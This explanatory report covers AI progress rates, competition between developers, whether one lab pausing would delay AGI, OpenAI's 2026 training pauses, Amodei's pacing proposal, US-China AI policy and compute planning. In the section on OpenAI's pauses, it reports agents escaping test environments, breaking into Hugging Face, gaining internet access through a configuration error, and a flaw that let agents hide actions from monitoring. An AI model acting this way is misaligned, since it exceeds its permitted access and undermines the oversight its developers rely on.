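The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration. The estimate is uncertain because only 17 models set a new record over the four years studied. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, and the interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI tested whether two straight lines fit the scores better than one, but it did not test a smooth curve, so the change may have been gradual.

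Companies releasing models sooner after training can't explain much of this speedup. At the old rate, the progress between April 2024 and December 2025 would have taken about 37 months instead of 20. To make up that difference without faster research, companies would have had to cut the wait before release by 17 months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so the wait was already much shorter than that.

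Reasoning models are a much better explanation. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The term covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer, so the analysis can't show which of them mattered.

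The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained them for. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

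OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 could still explain the acceleration, even though the first analysis dated the change to August at the latest. That analysis required the old and new trend lines to meet, so if scores jumped suddenly in September, the best fit would start the steeper line some months earlier. The METR time horizon also accelerated, with a break in October 2024.

Competition may have contributed to the development of reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so OpenAI had a reason to hurry. But OpenAI had probably begun the research well before then, and a developer with no competitors could have had the same idea. Competition more clearly affected progress after o1-preview's release, because four or five companies were soon improving reasoning models instead of one.

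Some of the measured acceleration may not be real progress, because companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem of companies reporting only their best results. But companies can still train for the tests, and they have more reason to when customers and investors compare them every few weeks.

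AI's help with AI research probably came too late to explain a change in 2024. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before is for October 2026.

State policy had more varied effects. Chinese developers receive vouchers for computing power and money from state-backed funds, as Taboga describes, while American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Technical commentators think the chip shortage is one reason DeepSeek learned to train models so cheaply. Governments adopted many of these policies because they see AI as a contest between countries, so policy is partly a result of competition as well as an alternative explanation for the pace of progress.

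### Secrecy and shared shortages

R1 showed users its full reasoning, which was unusual at the time. Other developers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, because a rival could use it as training data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that its models learned from such data, and Taboga describes the claims as contested.

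Training on a rival's answers may also be less useful than it sounds. A model trained this way learns what the original does when things go well, but not how to recover from mistakes that the original doesn't make. If the copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will make at least one in 63% of tasks with 100 steps. Secrecy and the limits of imitation both force rivals to repeat more of each other's research.

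However, secrecy has not kept the biggest ideas within one company for long. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models, but DeepSeek produced a comparable model within months.

The effects of competition are hard to study from outside. For example, outsiders can't easily tell whether pressure from rivals has led developers to move compute from safety work to capability research. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divides its compute between the two, but dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

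Compute shortages limit how much research extra money can buy. The cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, Wiblin reports. Old chips normally become cheaper as better ones arrive. Some of the money that AI companies spent in those months therefore paid for higher prices rather than more compute. The shortage also affected Moonshot, which had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all.

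Developers also compete for connections to the power grid, and a connection that one company secures is unavailable to its rivals. The world's AI compute is still growing quickly, but competition among developers accounts for only the part of that growth that higher prices caused.

### How far behind would AI be without competition?

Nobody has measured this, but a model of how AI progress depends on compute allows a rough estimate. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an AI's time horizon depends on its training compute and on how efficient its algorithms are, and algorithms improve as researchers run more experiments, which also takes compute. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute:

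future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. With human researchers' contribution included, halving compute growth would reduce the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that share algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate, though it levelled off a little for the largest models. The researchers consider this result consistent with the model but not decisive.

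They then used OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, which implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. This slowdown delays each milestone by several years compared with a continuation of the trend.

| Length of task | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If extra compute also becomes less useful as models grow, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

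The dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and it has recently doubled about every four. The faster doubling is also a problem for their model, in which the time horizon's growth should speed up only if compute growth does. The model also rules out the possibility that AI could speed up research without more compute, which would shorten the delays.

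We can still apply the model's basic rule to competition. If a developer's compute triples every year, having three times as much compute puts it one year ahead of where it would otherwise be. The table shows the gain for other amounts of extra compute.

| Leading developer's compute, relative to a world without rivals | AI progress brought forward by |
|---|---|
| The same | 0 months |
| 1.5 times | 4 months |
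| 2 times | 8 months |
| 3 times | 12 months |
| 5 times | 18 months |

Using this table requires an assumption about how much of the leading developer's compute is due to competition, and no data can settle that. The first two rows apply if customer demand would have paid for nearly all of that compute anyway, and the last two apply if investors would have lost interest in 2023 without a race.

The table refers to the leading developer's compute, not the industry's total. If three equal companies share that total, competition has to triple it just to give each as much compute as a single developer would have had. To put the leader a year ahead of that single developer, competition would have to raise the total ninefold.

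The same rule suggests that extra compute did not cause the acceleration of 2024. That acceleration had added 17 months of progress by the end of 2025. For compute to explain this, the leader would have needed almost five times as much as its earlier trend implied. The estimate of OpenAI's compute is rough, but it should still show a jump that large, and Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly constant rate.

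AI researchers' opinions suggest that competition has had a moderate effect. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought that less funding would have slowed progress substantially, but not as much as a slower fall in computing costs would have. Competition among AI developers probably contributed more to the funding than to the cheaper computing, since chips had been getting cheaper for decades before ChatGPT.

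## If one developer slowed down, would AGI arrive later?

If one company stopped working on AGI, its rivals would carry on and might build it only a little later. This replacement argument is a common reason for not slowing down alone. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

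### How long a delay one company could cause

Suppose the leading company would reach AGI in 36 months, and its nearest rival is four months behind and would reach it in 40. If the leader pauses and the rival keeps its pace, then:

delay to AGI = the leader's pause or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter

A one-month pause delays AGI by at most a month, while a two-year pause delays it by four months and the rival builds it. The delay can also be shorter than the pause, because the company can keep buying chips and planning experiments during it.

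The maximum delay is the same whether the leader slows down or stops. If the leader works at half speed, the rival catches up after eight months instead of four. By then the frontier is four months behind where it would have been, the same delay as if the leader had stopped, and the rival sets the pace from then on.

The rival may not keep its pace, though. The table shows what happens in this example if the leader stops for good and the rival changes speed.

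| Rival's speed after the leader stops | Months until AGI | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 36.4 | Under two weeks |
| Unchanged | 40 | 4 months |
| 10% slower | 44.4 | 8 months |
| 25% slower | 53.3 | 17 months |

A 10% change in the rival's speed matters about as much as its four-month lag. The rival might speed up if the leader's customers, investors and researchers move to it, or slow down if it feels less pressure or loses a source of ideas. A company that copies the leader's methods, or trains on the outputs of the leader's models, can stay four months behind for years without being able to go that fast alone. In that case, the lag would understate how much the leader's exit delays AGI.

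In Gan's model, when one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two also slow down somewhat, but AGI still arrives only about two months later.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), so the estimate also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States in AI.

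Epoch AI measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. It recalculated its Capabilities Index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and if the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

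Six months also fits the size of the gap better. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and at 15 points a year the frontier takes a little over six months to gain that much. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

Even six months may underestimate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn six months into nearly a year. It adds that companies hosting open models can degrade the models' performance, which might inflate the gap on private tests.

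The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (in a September 2026 report) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (in an October report).

These estimates measure past lags, but the replacement argument depends on how long followers would need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with a GPT-5.4 model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Zhipu could take longer than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

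If AGI needs one very large training run, followers with less compute could fall further behind, because they would have to wait longer to afford that run. A lag of a few months on today's benchmarks could therefore become a much longer lag in reaching AGI.

For a single American company, however, the nearest rival is another American company with closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored only 2.7 points higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index, a lead equal to about two months of progress. The uncertainty in those scores is much larger than the gap, so Google's model may have been just as capable.

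| Who stops | Who carries on | Longest delay if the others keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone, in April 2026 | Google, Anthropic and everyone else | About 2 months |
| All the developers of leading closed models | Developers of open-weight models | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, perhaps nearly a year on private ones |

So the four-month estimate is probably too long for one company stopping alone and too short for all the leading American companies stopping together.

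### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its training for safety reasons. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. When it announced the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

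Much of OpenAI kept working during the slowdown. Its *Pacing our model development* states that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and smaller-scale training and testing continued.

The next pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

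The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they could not have delayed AGI by more than a month, even if OpenAI had no rivals. The delay would probably have been much shorter, because other research continued in August. The hold on the largest run may have caused a longer delay, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within a week announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem.

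OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, didn't stop either. METR estimated that in October, just after OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have gone faster or slower if OpenAI had kept training.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own for a few weeks, even in a close race. OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping development of any system it can't sufficiently safeguard. It said the August security work came at "great cost". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Losing the lead to Anthropic for a year would cost far more, and the pauses are no evidence that OpenAI would accept that loss.

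Even an 11-day pause in training was useful for safety. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses the agents found before it resumed training.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR and Redwood Research separately reported new vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

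OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A rival willing to pause for exactly as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know sooner. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem of hidden progress, which makes companies less likely to slow down together.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

The most prominent call for a joint slowdown came from Amodei (2026), the head of one of the competing companies. He argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He did not want to halt training or end technical progress, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

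He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

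1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law and other rules may stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

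Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. The evaluators could tell rivals whether a company is keeping its commitments, though they don't slow development by themselves.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). He doesn't expect Anthropic to gain that time by slowing down alone, because of the replacement argument. Even if all American developers slowed down together, a Chinese developer six months behind would limit the delay to six months, unless it slowed down too.

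How much Chinese developers would have to slow down depends on how far away AGI is. If American companies would otherwise reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese ones in 42, delaying AGI by one year would require Chinese developers to work 12.5% more slowly, and delaying it by two years would require 30%. Amodei insists that pacing must not let China overtake the United States. He supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and against training on American models' answers. In this example, those policies would have to slow Chinese developers by 12.5% or 30%.

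Extra time might achieve less than Amodei hopes. Safety researchers learn from the most capable models and may soon use them as assistants, so slower AI progress could also slow safety progress. Amodei answers that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers have plenty to do before they need better models. People disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models about controlling much stronger ones. If they can't learn much, a pause is worth far less.

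#### How other companies replied

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

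Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That wouldn't directly delay a company that did so, since it could still use its model internally. But followers would have less to copy, which might put them further behind and give the leaders more room to slow down later.

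Rivals might also copy caution, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If rivals also copied a leading developer's slowdown, AGI could be delayed by more than the time they trail the leader.

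Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring example but doubts the overall strategy. Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and he thinks even its best practices are badly inadequate. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place. This objection matters because such a company could slow down without giving its main rival a reason to hurry.

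A safety practice is easier to copy than a slowdown. A company that brings in outside evaluators gives up some money and privacy, while one that goes 30% more slowly could lose its competitive position. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he wants rules that bind everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents their five elements as a minimum.

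#### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leaders want to protect themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports one interpretation of the essay, that it was marketing for the sale. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

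Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. As an example, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right about OpenAI, its voluntary promise to accept evaluators is weaker than it sounds, because the company could withdraw it, which it couldn't do with a legal requirement.

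Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its design. A limit on how fast each company may improve its models would preserve the current ranking, because nobody could catch up. A cap on how capable any model may be at a given date would reduce much of the leaders' advantage by letting followers close the gap. Amodei's wish to keep China behind fits the first kind of rule better, at least between countries. The critics have identified a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

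### Would China carry on?

The replacement argument has the most political weight when it is applied to countries. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

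Bessent claims that China would continue developing AI regardless of what the United States did, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the second claim. They say the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that another country is racing or will race. Under those assumptions, the countries face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as in RAND's model.

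Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out most of the danger, including the danger to the winner. A rushed AGI could escape its makers' control, a small group could use it to seize power, or a rival could start a war to stop the other side from getting it. They also doubt that being first would let a country dominate the others.

Danger alone doesn't refute Bessent, though. In RAND's model, when the danger was great enough, two cautious countries had no reason to accelerate, but once both were accelerating, neither gained by slowing down alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They argue that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation or deterrence, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

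#### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They contrast this with the United States, where a government commission in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. They warn that if the United States races to beat China, it could provoke China into racing too.

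Chinese companies are trying to build better models, though, and have stayed within months of the frontier with help from state subsidies. Even if China has no national plan to reach AGI first, its companies could still reach it soon after an American pause. The replacement argument therefore depends more on those companies than on the government's intentions.

The Chinese government's intentions matter more for Bessent's fear that China would pull ahead. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower already knows which methods work. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, so they might need a deliberate national effort to overtake American companies and stay ahead. If China isn't making that effort, the United States has some room to slow down, but the United States can't be sure that China wouldn't start once it saw a chance to win.

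At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the US and China to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is weak evidence of what China would do in a pause, because a leader would say this whether he feared AI or wanted the leading country to slow down.

#### What the two governments have agreed

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China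 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

The main new result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general and mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

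None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation meant to control or stifle the technology.

A limit on speed would also be hard to check. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government might therefore be unable to prove that the other side was cheating or that it was complying itself. An incident channel or a shared testing method would require much less trust, and could help the two sides learn what they can verify.

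The United States is meanwhile trying to slow China down without its consent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, and that China objected. If the restrictions work, China will fall further behind, and American developers could slow down for longer without being overtaken. But they could just as easily use the extra time to extend their lead, and the restrictions may make China less willing to agree to a joint limit.

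## How do companies and governments use AGI forecasts in planning?

A company ordering data centres and a government preparing for AGI may use the same forecast, but its median date doesn't help either of them much. The company's biggest risk is that AGI comes later than it planned, leaving it to pay for computers that earn too little, so it needs to know how likely a delay is. A government building safeguards is in most danger if AGI comes early, so it needs to know how likely that is.

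### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Dario Amodei explained in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies have to reserve data centres one or two years before they use them. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold every year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, which Amodei counted as a $5 trillion commitment over five years.

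He refused because the order would bankrupt Anthropic even if revenue reached $800 billion. The table shows how far revenue would fall short if growth were slower.

| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion order |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| None in 2026, tenfold in 2027 | $100 billion | $900 billion |
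| Threefold in both years | $90 billion | $910 billion |

The faster an AI company expects to grow, the larger the share of its expected revenue it loses if that growth comes a year late. A one-year delay costs a company a sixth of its expected revenue if it planned to grow by 20% a year, and nine-tenths if it planned to grow tenfold a year.

Patel thought this caution contradicted Amodei's own forecast. Amodei sees about an even chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance within ten. He means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any digital work. Patel argued that somebody with this forecast should want the largest data centre available, and that Anthropic's orders looked more like those of a company that expects trillions in revenue ten years from now.

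Amodei replied that he was forecasting two dates. The AI might exist in a year or two, but customers might take another one or two years, or even five, to spend trillions on it. For example, a drug designed by AI still has to go through clinical trials. He finds it hard to imagine that the industry won't have trillions in revenue before 2030, but a company that placed orders expecting that revenue in 2027 would be bankrupt by then.

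Judging by his own figures, he seems consistent. In a simplified example, he assumed that $50 billion of compute used to serve customers brings in $150 billion, or three dollars for each dollar spent. An extra dollar of compute is then worth ordering if the chance of selling it is more than one in three. If there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives in time, and a 40% chance that customers then pay for it within the year, the chance of selling the compute is 20%. The company shouldn't order it, even though it thinks the AI is as likely as not to arrive in time. The real threshold is less exact, because the option of using unsold compute for research lowers it and the risk of bankruptcy raises it.

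A company deciding how much compute to buy may feel pressure to act on a rival's forecast, even one it doesn't believe. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would gain a company much more than buying $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

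Amodei thinks the industry as a whole is already spending in line with the forecast. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this would roughly triple every year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He worked this out in his head during the interview by extending a trend rather than adding up orders that companies have placed.

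#### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than in Amodei's fastest case. Steady tenfold growth would have brought it to a little under $50 billion by September 2026, but it was around $65 billion. Amodei had said that Anthropic's compute orders would not cover a full tenfold increase, so the company probably had less compute than it could have sold.

He says such errors largely determine whether an AI company makes a profit. A company chooses its total compute in advance, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. The middle row of this table is his example, and the other two apply the same ratios to lower and higher demand.

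| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

If revenue arrives later than a company forecast, the company loses money but has more compute for research than it planned. If revenue arrives earlier, the company makes a large profit but has less compute for research than it planned. An overoptimistic forecast could therefore speed up research, and bring AGI sooner, for as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

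Amodei also accused some competitors of placing $100 billion orders without having "written down the spreadsheet". He named no company and gave no evidence, and he benefits if Anthropic looks more prudent than its competitors.

OpenAI has made one of the largest known commitments. In October 2025 it contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to OpenAI (2025). That is about eight times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The announcement gave no period for the purchase, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue OpenAI needs each year to pay for it.

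OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike an outside forecaster, OpenAI can spend more to meet that date and can decide what counts as success. The goal is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI plans to use its compute than of when AGI will arrive.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft was set to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so how long it kept them depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's public statements. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

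A contract of this kind needs a test for AGI that both sides accept. The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague, which may be why the companies later agreed on the requirement of about $100 billion for early investors. That test depended on how much money a system made rather than how capable it was, so a merely useful system with enough customers could have counted as AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their process for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The new terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose by letting it keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

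The panel's decision would still have been worth a lot of money, because OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Quartz (2026) reports that the rate was 20%, citing a person familiar with the deal who spoke to CNBC. If OpenAI had revenue of $100 billion a year, a verdict two years earlier would have saved it $40 billion. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, but would have recovered roughly a quarter of it through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI. The two companies therefore had opposite financial interests in a question on which experts sharply disagree. Their announcement did not explain how the panel would decide.

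Under terms changed in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a maximum total. OpenAI says they are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Quartz both concluded that the payments no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI.

The new terms are much easier to plan around because they depend on a fixed year, 2030, rather than on when a panel recognises something it has not publicly defined. The change came a little over four months before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Under the old terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision.

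### Safety plans that rely on future AI

In its 2025 plan for AGI safety, Google DeepMind treats AGI by 2030 as plausible. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the company also emphasises that future AI could improve human oversight of AI systems, or even replace it with automated methods. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and using it to align more powerful systems.

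Such plans work only if AI becomes good enough to help with safety before it becomes too dangerous to control, and if safety researchers have enough time in between to use it. These conditions matter more than the date AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect 9 to 18 months between the Automated Coder and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If that is right, a safety team may have about a year with very capable assistants, whether that period starts in 2028 or 2045.

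A later date would still help with preparation. A team that has until 2045 can first test its methods on many generations of weaker models, while a team that has until 2028 would have to rely on methods that exist now or that the AI invents.

A company may also fail to provide the resources its plans call for. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to its alignment plan, but it never kept the promise, according to a report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the plan in 2024.

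### The United States: a race with no date

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, because a system could match ordinary people at everything and still be worse at mathematics than a leading mathematician.

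The recommendation does not give a year, although the case for such a programme depends heavily on timing. If companies will build AGI in 2027, a new government project would barely have hired its staff by then. If AGI is 40 years away, a crash programme would spend most of its money on methods that later researchers abandon. A Manhattan Project makes the most sense if AGI is perhaps five to 15 years away, and to justify one, the commission would have had to argue that it is. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

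The idea nevertheless suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about it and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, with little interest in regulating AI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race has a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. If the finish line is an AI that lets one country dominate all others, a government should care intensely about being first and much less about anything afterwards. If there is no such point, the United States and China are competing as they do in many industries, and whichever falls behind can catch up. The slogan fits both cases, so a reader can't infer from it whether or when the administration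 expects AGI.

#### A committee that ends in 2027

Congress eventually passed a law that mentions AGI, but it created a committee rather than a crash programme. The US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced in July 2025, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By the time the proposal became part of the annual defence act in December, the committee had been renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) sets out its tasks.

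The committee has to write a policy for military use of AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It also has to analyse how AI is likely to develop over several planning periods, what rivals such as China might do with AGI, and how commanders could keep the ability to override an AI. The Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member, and the strategy must estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the military would need.

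Congress adopted no forecast of its own, which was sensible given how much forecasters disagree. Its request covers several periods, so it allows for AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2050. However, the section doesn't define AGI, which the committee has to prepare for, though it does define artificial intelligence and even "innovation ecosystem".

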